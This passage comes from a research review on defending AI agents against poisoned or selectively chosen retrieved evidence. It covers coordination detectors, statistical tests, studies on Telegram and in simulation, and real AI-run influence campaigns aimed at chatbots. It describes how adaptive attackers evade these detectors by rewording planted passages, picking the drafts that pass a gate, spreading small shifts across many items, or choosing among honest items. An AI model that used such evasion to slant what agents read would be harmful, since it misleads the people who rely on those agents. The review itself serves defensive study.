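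A good second check needs information from an independent source. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) compares the source listed for a software package in a registry with a separate, signed record of the package's build. In simulated attacks on the registry, this check certified none of 450 malicious sources, while a baseline that trusted the registry accepted all of them. But in a separate set of real decisions, independent confirmation existed for only a minority. The rest would have to go to a person or to a source the developer had chosen in advance to trust.

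Replacing deleted passages also reduces the harm from false alarms. On honest queries where CoordGuard had removed a group, accuracy was 0.219 with the original passages, 0.145 after the deletion, and 0.279 once Li and colleagues had filled the gaps with other relevant passages. However, a working system can't guarantee that the replacements contain no planted text.

### General tests for unusual groups

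CoordGuard's score is a formula made for one task. Statisticians have more general methods for deciding whether a group is unusual, and these don't require a theory of how attackers behave.

#### Comparing two collections

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, describe a way to judge whether two collections of items come from the same source. It uses a kernel k, which is a measure of how similar two items are. Let x and x′ be different items from the first collection, and y and y′ different items from the second. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

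MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If both collections come from the same source, items are on average as similar across the collections as within them, so the expected MMD² is zero. If, for example, planted passages have an average similarity of 0.92 to one another, honest passages 0.76 to one another, and the two kinds 0.75 to each other, MMD² is 0.92 + 0.76 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.18. With a suitable kernel and enough data, the test can detect any difference between two sources.

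Five passages are not enough data. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and m items in each collection, one version of the test raises an alarm when a slightly different estimate of MMD reaches

√(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))),

where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With m = 5 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 2.18. The estimate can never exceed √2, or about 1.41, so this version can't raise an alarm whatever the passages contain. It needs at least 12 items in each collection, and even then only an almost total difference would count. Gretton and colleagues also give less cautious thresholds, which they estimate from the data and which work better in practice.

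Whatever the threshold, Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee detection from a fixed number of items without assuming something about the difference. Suppose someone collects 25 honest passages at random and draws five from that stock, returning each one before the next draw. In 65% of cases the five are all different, which makes them statistically identical to five fresh honest passages. A test that uses only those five can't reveal that they came from a small stock.

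A developer therefore has to guess what kind of difference to look for and choose a kernel to match. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) used MMD to check whether a company's service was running the language model it advertised. It warns that kernels able to detect any difference given enough data may detect little in small samples. A simpler kernel that compared texts position by position worked well for the changes the paper targeted, although it couldn't detect every other kind.

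#### Learning a boundary around normal groups

*One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* (Muandet and Schölkopf, 2013) describes a method that starts from many groups that are mostly normal. It represents each group by its average position in a space defined by a kernel and draws a boundary around most of the groups. The developer chooses roughly what fraction of them to leave outside. The method treats a new group as anomalous if it falls outside the boundary.

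A group's position in this space reflects its spread and shape as well as its centre. In one test, the method found groups of points tilted 60 degrees from the normal groups. A method that used only each group's centre had missed them. In another test, the normal groups were 505 clusters of 10 to 15 galaxies, and the anomalies were 50 artificial clusters of ordinary galaxies picked at random. A third test used simulated particle collisions, with 200 to 500 particles per group. The best of five methods had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.82 in that test, depending on the mass of the target particle.

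These results are somewhat optimistic. Muandet and Schölkopf had no labelled anomalies to help them choose the settings, so they tried several and reported the best result for each method. A defender couldn't do that without examples of real attacks. *Group Anomaly Detection using Deep Generative Models* (2018) also notes that the method's parameters need to be chosen carefully.

An agent's log could supply hundreds of reference groups, but each might contain only five passages. The method also assumes that all normal groups come from a common source. Passages about valves and passages about football lie in different parts of the embedding space, so comparing them directly would mostly detect the change of topic.

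### Normal for a question nobody has asked

CoordGuard reduces the topic problem by using relative measures, such as how similar the passages are to the question and to one another. A developer can then compare a new query's score with the scores of n honest queries on other topics. In the version of the gate calibrated on 500 queries, Li and colleagues calculate

p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

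and intervene when p is no greater than a chosen α. If the new query comes from the same population as the honest ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most α. This worked about as expected: for α of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the gate intervened on 5.4%, 9.6%, 20.6% and 30.8% of honest queries.

The guarantee holds only on average across queries. Suppose one honest query in twenty is about a small company with a single useful source. The gate could flag every one of these and about 5% of the others and still have an overall false-positive rate of 10%. A purchasing agent that mostly deals with small suppliers would then get false alarms on most of its honest queries. Li and colleagues say that developers must recalibrate after any change to the retriever, the embedding model, the collection or the number of passages.

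A narrower baseline would be fairer, but it leaves fewer examples. With only nine comparable queries, p can't fall below 0.10, so a gate with α = 0.05 would never intervene. The agent could also compare today's passages with those it retrieved for the same question last month. This fails for a new supplier, which has no earlier passages to compare. For an old supplier, it would flag genuine news as readily as a manipulation campaign.

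In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) show most clearly how much the baseline matters. They planted ten documents around each target question in a collection of 100,000. Each document passed a filter that rejects texts relevant to suspiciously many questions. The ten documents filled the retrieved top ten, and the reader model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets.

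Pathak and Sharma then trained a classifier on thousands of attacks and honest uploads, using every feature that a defender could calculate when the documents arrive. It separated attacks from ordinary uploads perfectly (AUC 1.00). But its AUC was only 0.46, about the same as guessing, against honest uploads placed in the same sparsely covered part of the embedding space as the attacks, because it had learned to recognise unusual topics rather than attacks. When set to flag 1% of a mixed stream of honest uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the matched honest uploads.

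They support this with a general bound. For any detector that uses the same information,

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that attacks and honest uploads give to any event. If the two look alike in every respect, TV is zero, and the detector flags honest uploads as often as attacks. But whether TV is near zero in practice depends on the honest uploads. Pathak and Sharma created the matched ones by moving the embeddings of real document groups, so their result shows what would happen if specialist uploads looked like that, and not how often they do.

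### Information from outside the text

One reply to these results is that detectors need better information. Pathak and Sharma gave their detector two more facts that become available only after people start using the documents: how recently someone added them, and how many different questions retrieve them. Many questions should retrieve a new set of documents on a real topic, but only one retrieved their attack documents. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, the new detector caught every attack with a false-positive rate of 1%.

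If one query in 1,000 were attacked, even that detector would raise about ten false alarms for each attack it caught. It would also have trouble with an honest document that only one person asks about, and with an attack on a popular question. Still, the improvement from 4.2% to 100% is strong evidence that the missing information mattered more than the choice of classifier.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) supports the same conclusion for ratings by groups of accounts. In one simulation, attackers distorted the ratings without acting as a fixed team. A detector based on ratings had an AUC of 0.748, while one based on accounts acting together had an AUC of 0.500. In another simulation, fixed teams gave normal ratings, and the ratings detector had an AUC of 0.500 while the other had 1.000. An AUC of 0.500 is no better than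 guessing, so a defender who used only one of these signals would have missed the attack in one of these two simulations.

For retrieved documents, the obvious extra signal is provenance. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) counts two records as independent only if someone can trace both to recognised original sources and the records share no source. Different web addresses or wording do not make records independent. This rule avoids a weakness Bara measured in a program that merged reports with similar embeddings. Changing how alike the reports looked changed the number of groups by 1.425 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero.

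Checking provenance has limits too. Bara points out that two reports with separate sources may still share an unrecorded cause, as when two surveys sample the same unrepresentative population. He adds that people who want to appear independent may lie about their sources. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that its most effective defence was to exclude any document missing from an approved list. But the list could not be used to tell a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment, and users of building regulations most need the latest amendments.

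The filter also didn't check the descriptions of the rules that the software had already extracted from every document. In 14 of 16 cases, wording from a genuine but unlisted amendment reached the model through these descriptions, and all the attacks that still succeeded used the same route.

### When the content contains no intent

The other reply is that the texts may contain no evidence of intent for analysis to find. A seller could post the same ten reviews that ten satisfied customers could write, and any program that reads only the texts must give the same result for both. Bara makes the same point about copying in a proof about two agreeing reports.

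This second reply is correct about content alone, but it doesn't refute the first, because provenance is not part of the content. Together they suggest that a text-only detector should be used to start an inquiry, not to settle it. The filters in Lee and Kim's benchmark and CoordGuard's gate are both informative, but an agent that deleted everything either one flagged would make too many mistakes.

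An agent often doesn't need to know the intent behind the reviews. Suppose the ten favourable reviews of supplier A all repeat one honest customer's blog post. Together they count as one piece of evidence, which raises the probability that A is better from 20% to 27%. If the seller wrote all ten, and would have written them whichever supplier was better, they provide no evidence and the probability stays at 20%. The agent should buy from B in both cases, so it mainly needs to find out how many independent sources there are. The marketplace does need to know who wrote the reviews and why before it bans the seller, and it can use its account records to investigate.

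## What if the attacker knows the detector?

Most of the detection rates given so far were measured on attacks that did little to avoid the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and chooses the set of inputs to evade it. How to handle such an attacker is the second point on which the four views disagree. A robust vote can be proven to withstand one, up to a limit on the number of planted items, but a detector has no such proof and works only if hiding puts the attacker at some disadvantage.

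An attacker who evades the detector usually has less influence on the agent. Suppose a seller wants to move the purchasing agent's odds for supplier A from 1:4 to 1:1. The likelihood ratios of the planted reviews then have to multiply to 4. With two reviews, each needs a ratio of 2; with ten, 1.15; and with forty, 1.035. Weaker reviews attract less suspicion, but the agent has to read all forty for the attack to work, which won't happen if it retrieves only five passages.

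Spreading the same total push over more reviews also hides it only partly from a detector that adds up their scores. Going from ten reviews to forty cuts the push in each review to a quarter but only halves the detector's signal-to-noise ratio, because the total push stays the same while the random variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of reviews.

An attacker can make some changes that help evade detection without weakening the attack. In Lee and Kim's benchmark, rewording the planted passages made them both harder to catch and more effective. Li and colleagues' attackers could defeat a strict CoordGuard gate just by choosing among several drafts. Only after making such changes does an attacker have to trade effectiveness for stealth.

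### Signals that are rare and weak

Statisticians have worked out how rare and weak a signal can be before no test can detect it. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) begins with a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of her 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey's "higher criticism" judges the tests together by comparing the share that are significant with the share expected by chance.

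To apply this to an agent's inputs, give each of n items a suspicion score, scaled so that honest items have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An item's p-value is the probability that an honest item would score at least as high. If F(α) is the share of items with a p-value of at most α, the higher criticism statistic is

HC = max over α of √n × (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The top of the fraction is the excess over chance, and the bottom scales it to the usual random variation. At α = 0.05, Tukey's story gives −0.43, so the psychologist has found no excess. Donoho and Jin take the largest value over a range of α because the defender doesn't know where the excess will appear. Their later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), recommends leaving out p-values below 1/n, which can distort the result. With that change, honest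 data give a value above about 3.2 to 3.3 only 5% of the time, for n between 1,000 and 125,000.

#### The detection boundary

Suppose an attacker shifts the scores of a small share ε of the items upwards by μ standard deviations. Write

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n),

so that a higher β means a rarer signal and a higher r a stronger one. For β between ½ and 1, the detection boundary is

ρ(β) = β − ½ if β ≤ ¾, and (1 − √(1 − β))² if β > ¾.

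The rarer the shifted items are, the larger their shift has to be for a test to detect them. If r is above ρ(β), higher criticism's rates of false alarms and missed attacks both approach zero as n grows, and the test doesn't require knowing how many items the attacker shifted or by how much. If r is below ρ(β), every possible test becomes no better than guessing as n grows.

Finding the shifted items is harder than detecting that there are some. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, give the boundary for picking out most of them as r = β, and a higher one for picking out all of them without a mistake. Take 10,000 items of which 40 are shifted, so that β is about 0.6:

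| Goal | Strength required | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that some items are shifted | r > 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Pick out most of the shifted items | r > 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Pick out exactly the shifted items | r > 2.67 | 7.0 |

Between 1.4 and 3.3, a defender could in theory detect that a campaign exists but not identify which items belong to it. Such an alarm could start an investigation or make the agent more cautious, but a filter couldn't use it to choose which items to delete.

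#### What happens with 10,000 items

These boundaries apply as n grows without limit, and 10,000 items are too few for the first one to be a working threshold. Donoho and Jin show that a weak shift is easiest to detect by counting scores above about twice its size. For a shift of 1.4, that cutoff is 2.8. About 25 honest items would score above it, give or take 5, and the 40 shifted items would add only about three.

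A shift of 2.5 would raise an alarm more often than not, because only about two honest items should score above 3.5 and the attacker's items would add about six. The attacker's other 34 items would remain hidden among the honest ones. Even with a shift of 3.3, a cutoff of 3.3 would catch only about 20 of the attacker's 40 items, along with five honest ones.

Donoho and Jin warn that the number of items needed near the boundary can become enormous. In their simulation of a million items, with 1,000 shifted by about 2.04, the statistic clearly separated the two cases.

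### Who can pool the data

With five or ten passages, this theory is almost no help. Suppose one passage out of ten has a shift of 1.4. A test based on the highest score, with a false-positive rate of 5%, would catch it about 16% of the time. If three passages out of five are planted, the signal isn't rare, so averaging the scores is a better test than looking for a few unusual ones.

The result favours defenders who can pool data from many queries or users, such as a search engine, a marketplace, or a company that runs agents for thousands of customers. A thousand queries with ten passages each supply the 10,000 items in the example, more than any single customer's agent could collect.

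Pooling also makes the test sensitive to small errors in the assumed distribution of honest scores. If the standard deviation of honest scores were 1.05 instead of 1, about 38 honest items would exceed 2.8 instead of about 25. That difference is four times the number of high scores the attacker added in the example. When Donoho and Jin applied the method to gene data, they used the data themselves to rescale the scores and avoid this kind of problem. They also report that the basic method can work poorly when items are strongly correlated, as honest articles copied from one wire story would be.

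An attacker who cares about only one large purchase can avoid the pool by planting items for that query alone. Pooling therefore protects best against campaigns that target many people or run for a long time.

### Language-model campaigns on Telegram

Social platforms are a good place to test pooled detection, but researchers rarely know which real accounts belong to a campaign. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) got around this by adding invented campaigns to real data. The real data were 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. A language model then wrote posts for five to 20 extra channels. Each imitated a real channel's style and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that promoted a fictional story.

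They tried 20 kinds of campaign, three times each, against five detectors:

| What the detector compares | AUC when it works | AUC when the campaign changes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for paraphrases |
| Shared links | 1.00 with a shared link | About 0.5 without one |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 for simultaneous posts | 0.42–0.54 for posts spread over hours |
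| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for paraphrases with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 without such names |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 for four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 for one a day without distinctive names |

The first three detectors rely on habits that an operator with a language model can drop without effort. Meaning is harder to disguise because a campaign has to keep making its claim. The detector that looks for similar meaning found campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as campaigns in a single language.

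The detector did much worse against quiet campaigns than the AUC suggests. When each campaign channel posted one paraphrase per day, an analyst who inspected the ten highest-scoring channels would have found about one campaign channel. When each channel rewrote the story in its own voice, the analyst would usually have found none. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels that did this, the detector would also have flagged 16.6% of the honest channels, or about 32.

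Those false alarms affected 29% of the channels that aggregate reports from public sources and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same agencies or echo one another were most at risk, which is the "benign co-relevance" that caused trouble for CoordGuard. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns would mostly penalise particular political communities.

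The campaigns became hard to find by publishing a quarter as much, which illustrates the trade-off between stealth and effect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not measure how much persuasion this would lose. The campaigns also followed fixed recipes instead of adjusting to the detector's scores, so a fully adaptive attacker could probably do better.

#### When honest text also comes from a model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which one language model wrote for both the campaign and 100 ordinary channels. The meaning detector had identified one type of campaign perfectly in real data, but its AUC for that type was only about 0.6 in the simulation. This was partly because the campaign channels published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten, but the larger cause was that the ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for similarity of meaning than real ones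 did.

Using one model for everyone exaggerates the problem. But honest web pages may become more alike as more people write with the same few models, which would make it harder for an agent's detector to tell them from an attacker's pages.

The simulation also produced a new kind of false alarm. When ordinary channels could read the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them started repeating its story in their own words. The detector then flagged some of those channels as members of the campaign, because similar content doesn't show whether someone is running a campaign or has been persuaded by it.

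An attacker who adapts may still evade a detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes one such detector, built to catch secret cooperation between agents. It had an AUC of 1.00 on schemes like those in its training data, but did substantially worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Simulated campaigns and real ones

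Testing a detector against attackers who adapt requires many campaigns whose members are known. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that could supply them. Language models play campaign operators and ordinary users on an artificial social network. The campaign goes through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. A manager agent reads progress reports and sends private guidance to the operators. The largest run had 100,000 ordinary users and 10,000 operators.

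For their main experiments, which were smaller, Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of simulations per campaign. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and one run in each pair also had 1,000 operators. Compared with the runs without operators, one campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 10. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

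A model rated how persuasive each post was, and a fixed formula converted the ratings into changes of opinion, so these shifts are not evidence about human persuasion, and Olejnik and colleagues don't claim they are. The simulation also had no detector, so the manager could adapt to how opinions were moving but had nothing to evade. The useful part for defenders is the record, which traces each change of opinion to the posts and accounts behind it. Someone could add a detector, let the manager see its alarms, and measure how much influence the campaign loses by avoiding them.

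Language models already run campaigns on real networks. In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post summarised a New York Times investigation into thousands of fake accounts run by AI agents. Investigators traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The agents used freely available Chinese models and handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

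One of the firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company denies running influence campaigns and describes the work as defensive research. Its co-founder said it had bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents were not very good at boosting engagement. If that is accurate, working accounts are still much harder to obtain than text.

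*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a news report on the same campaigns, calls them "crude" but says they caught the attention of US intelligence and major technology companies. This is weak evidence that detection is keeping up, because investigators can only describe the campaigns they found. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion is still an open question.

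### Choosing among honest items

A coordination detector can look for traces of all these campaigns, because someone has to write and post the messages. The hardest case is an attacker who plants nothing and only chooses which honest items the agent receives. Anyone who controls a search ranking, a feed or a folder of documents can do this. If they select ten reviews by ten customers who have never met, the reviews share no author, server or posting schedule for the detector to find.

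Suppose supplier A has 100 honest, independent reviews, half of them favourable, and the purchasing agent reads ten. Each favourable review multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. All 100 reviews together would cancel out and leave the probability at 20%. An attacker who picks the ten can change that:

| Favourable reviews among the ten | Agent's probability that A is better | Chance of at least this many in a random draw |
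|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 63% |
| 6 | 36% | 37% |
| 7 | 56% | 16% |
| 8 | 74% | 4.6% |
| 9 | 87% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.06% |

Ten favourable reviews out of ten would look suspicious to anyone who knew about the other 90. Seven are enough to make the agent buy from A, and a random draw would produce seven or more about one time in six. The attacker can therefore look less suspicious and still get the purchase, because the agent's confidence, though lower, only has to cross a threshold.

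A defender can look for a pattern in the selector's choices instead of the authors' behaviour. Seven favourable reviews are only 1.3 standard deviations above the average of five. But if one search tool made the same choice for ten suppliers with equally divided reviews, the total would be 4.2 standard deviations above chance. Since every result from that tool is slanted, a running total for each tool, such as CUSUM, would be enough, and the defender wouldn't need higher criticism.

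The defender does need to know what the tool left out. Honest tools don't draw at random either. They may put recent or popular reviews first, which can favour one supplier without any intent to manipulate. And if the attacker slants only one purchase, there is no pattern across purchases to detect. Usman's comparison of mirrored sets doesn't help here, because it can't show whether a particular selection was fair.

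The agent can sometimes choose what it sees instead of relying on the selector. It could draw its own ten reviews at random, or ask the marketplace how many of the 100 are favourable. This works for reviews because they are easy to count and the marketplace has them all. It wouldn't have helped with the Charlie Hebdo posts, where there was no complete list to sample from and the agent's mistake was in how it connected the facts.

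## How exposed are today's agents?

Every defence against harmless-looking items has drawbacks, even when there is no attack. The four views differ, thirdly, on whether current agents face enough danger to justify those drawbacks. Experiments can measure how much slanted evidence changes an agent's decisions. How often anyone supplies such evidence is harder to measure, because investigators see only the campaigns they catch.

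### Five posts that predict the effect of forty-five

Usman offers developers a way to measure an agent's exposure before they deploy it, called the "counterfactual evidence audit". Testing every model on every decision with long feeds is expensive, so the audit uses short ones. It measures Δ, the average difference between an agent's decisions after two mirrored sets of five posts, and takes the result as its prediction of Δ for 45 other posts.

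The posts came from a pool of 100 about remote work, written by the small model Gemma 4-e4b. The pool had 20 posts at each of five positions, from strongly for the office to strongly for remote work, with equal numbers of calm, measured, heated and inflammatory posts at each position. This let Usman match the two sides in strength and tone. The longer sets had 35 posts for one side and ten neutral ones, and reused no posts from the audit. The agent then made six decisions, such as whether to expand the company's offices and whether attendance should count in performance reviews. Each decision used the same 0 to 2 scale as before, and a negative Δ means the agent moved towards the side the posts favoured.

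Usman fixed the procedure in advance and tested it on LFM2.5, Granite 4 and Apertus, three models not used to develop it. This gave 18 combinations of model and decision, with 20 pairs of runs for each. The rank correlation between the five-post and 45-post effects was 0.855, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The predictions had an average error of 0.167, compared with 0.436 for always predicting no effect and 0.369 for predicting each decision from how other models had responded to it. The audit therefore detects something specific to the model as well as to the question.

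The audit also works as a rough alarm. Usman flagged a combination if its five-post Δ was at least 0.20 in either direction. All nine flagged combinations had a 45-post effect at least that large, though one was in the opposite direction from the five-post Δ. The audit missed four others with 45-post effects between 0.20 and 0.35. A flag is therefore a good reason to run a full test, but the absence of one doesn't show that an agent is safe.

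A single score per model would have hidden most of this variation. On the choice between office and remote work, Granite 4 moved a full step (−1.00) while LFM2.5 hardly moved (0.05). Apertus moved by −0.85 on that decision but by +0.35 on performance reviews, where posts favouring the office made it less inclined to reward attendance.

### Order, format and warnings

In the 50-post test described at the start, the selection of posts changed Llama 3.2-3B's decisions, but their order had no significant effect. Gemma 4-e4b chose the hybrid policy in every run, including all 50 without any posts. The test therefore shows a selection effect in only one model, though the audits found similar effects in several others.

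Usman next gave seven open models the same 45 posts as a dossier of retrieved documents instead of a feed. The models that had moved most with the feed also tended to move most with the dossier (a rank correlation of 0.750). The five-post audit predicted the dossier's effect less well, at 0.631, and with only seven models, that result could be due to chance. Developers of RAG systems would do better to run the audit with documents in the format their system uses.

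A warning that an untrusted ranking system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one viewpoint barely helped. It reduced the effect by an average of only 0.025 across the seven models. The most responsive model, OLMo 3, still had a Δ of −0.84 with the warning, compared with −1.02 without it. One likely reason is that the warning didn't identify the favoured side or what was missing, so the agent couldn't tell how to correct for the bias. The warning in Hu and colleagues' Grounded Monitor worked better, but it concerned a specific claim and allowed the agent to answer "uncertain".

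Even a balanced dossier, with 20 posts for each side and five neutral ones, shifted the models' choices by 0.12 to 0.48 from those they made without any posts. A developer who compares an attacked agent only with one that has read nothing could mistake this shift for manipulation.

### A weaker effect on Codex

Usman also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna. With 45 posts, none of the 18 combinations of model and decision showed a statistically significant effect. This is the best evidence that stronger agents are harder to steer by selection, but the test could detect only large effects.

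The significance test computes how often an average difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if each pair of runs were equally likely to differ in either direction. If m pairs differ, all in the same direction, that probability is 2 × (½)ᵐ. Correcting for 18 comparisons multiplies it by 18, so m must be at least 10 to bring it below 0.05. With 20 pairs, Δ must therefore be at least 0.5 in size. An effect of 0.20, which counted as material for the open models, could not pass the test. Sol and Luna both reached −0.40 on performance reviews, which is also too small to pass.

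Five posts moved Codex more than 45 did. Averaged over the six decisions, Luna's Δ was about −0.68 with five posts and −0.17 with 45. The short sets contained no neutral posts, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an agent that retrieves five passages more closely resembles the short test, so the weak effect at 45 is only partly reassuring. But Usman prohibited tools and browsing, and a deployed agent that can search for opposing arguments might be harder to steer.

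Luna had also been the most resistant of seven models to the split instructions described earlier, but it was the most responsive of the three Codex versions to ordinary posts. Training an agent to ignore commands hidden in its data won't necessarily make it notice that the data are one-sided, because these are different abilities.

Usman's results all come from synthetic posts on one subject, and no human readers checked that the two sides were equally persuasive. The clear effects come from small open models, mostly with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The high acceptance rates under Generative Montage came from models released before 2026. The two newer models that followed Shao and colleagues' instruction to count each source once might respond more to a warning about selection than the small models did. However, that experiment tested repeated reports, not slanted choices.

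### Campaigns written for chatbots

In these experiments, the attacker decides everything the agent reads. On the open web, an operator has to publish a page, get a search tool to fetch it, get the model to use it, and change what someone decides. An operator can succeed at the first stage and fail at the rest, so a large number of published pages is weak evidence of influence.

#### Local news sites in the US midterms

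In October 2026 the US broadcaster NPR put 37 questions about election candidates to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), a summary of the investigation, ChatGPT cited a network of partisan sites in 19 answers, and 17 of these cited a site posing as a local news outlet. Gemini cited none of the sites and declined to answer seven questions. None of the sites appeared on Google's first page of results or in its AI Overview. But earlier that month one of them had ranked above the election reference site Ballotpedia, until Google acted on what it called a policy violation, so their absence from Google may partly reflect that intervention.

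One question was which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann. When NPR later ran a query five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon in every answer but praised McCann's plan in only some.

This is strong evidence that the Beacon was cited, but weaker evidence that it changed the answers, because NPR couldn't compare them with answers from a web without the Beacon, and McCann may have had the most detailed plan. The test didn't measure whether any voter changed their mind. NPR also asked each of its 37 questions only once, so the share of about half could easily differ in a second run.

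The security firm VisionHeight linked 37 sites through their registration records. All were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. NPR couldn't find out who was responsible, and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement. The articles might have passed most filters, since many of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records.

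A detector that compared only the passages retrieved for one question could also have missed the network, because each of the ten local news sites in NPR's House sample promoted a different candidate. Comparing sites cited for different races reveals the connection. The sites also gave AI crawlers plain-text lists of their articles. Most websites don't provide such lists, but an honest publisher may also want its articles to be easy for chatbots to read.

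#### The Hanover Institute

*124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) summarises a Guardian investigation into the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which calls itself a research institute but apparently does not exist as a legal entity. Between 6 and 14 August, its site published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words, mostly under headlines worded like questions to a chatbot. A New York media company registered the site with the US Justice Department as material distributed on behalf of the Israeli government.

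That filing identified the sponsor, and the reports contained other signs of central production. One study of antisemitic Facebook comments appeared 454 times across 88 reports, and 55 reports attributed casualty or aid figures to "a party to the events". The reports also drew heavily on the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International, so someone checking their citations one by one might find little wrong. The Guardian objected to how the reports consistently framed the evidence.

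These figures show only that the reports were published, not that a chatbot cited any of them, let alone that a reader changed their view. This campaign would be easier to contain than the local news sites, because a limit on items per source would stop 124 reports on one site from counting as 124 independent sources.

#### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the users had asked ChatGPT to write social media posts and to remove signs that the writers were Russian. The institute listed at least three current or former Council experts, none of whom had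 heard of it, and named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

The campaign published widely but reached few people. OpenAI placed it at the low end of level three on a six-level scale of reach. Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, adds that some associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. The campaign used ChatGPT to write its posts, which is not evidence that chatbots repeat propaganda.

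OpenAI could see the accounts' activity, but an agent reading the institute's website could not. The agent could still check public clues. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copied from elsewhere, so an agent could search for the originals. It could also check a claimed partnership on the partner's own site. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place fabricated papers on genuine research platforms. An agent that trusts a platform's name could mistake a paper placed there by the campaign for independent confirmation.

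### Does flooding the web work?

The best-known dispute concerns the Pravda network, about 150 sites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It described a strategy called "LLM grooming", in which operators flood the web so that models absorb their claims in training or find them through search. Lawfare, a publication on national security, treats the network as a deliberate attempt to corrupt chatbots. The sites mostly republish state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), so there are far fewer original sources than sites.

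Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much smaller effects than NewsGuard did. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and Bern, using separate instances of each chatbot. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support disinformation. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

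All 34 references to Pravda sites came in response to ten narrowly worded questions, and none came in response to the three about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the references result from "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, rather than successful grooming. They argue that if grooming worked, the references should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

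Their average covers a lot of variation. Almost all the references were in answers from Copilot, which answered the ten narrow questions 80 times. If every reference had been Copilot's, it would have cited the network in about 43% of those answers. Many of those answers treated the claim with caution, but about a third of the answers that didn't support the false claim presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". The models date from spring 2025, so this study and NewsGuard's are both weak evidence about current models.

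The two explanations are also compatible. A shortage of reliable pages explains why a search tool returns a bad one, but someone still has to write the bad page, and may have chosen its topic because of the shortage. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately.

### A single page in an empty topic

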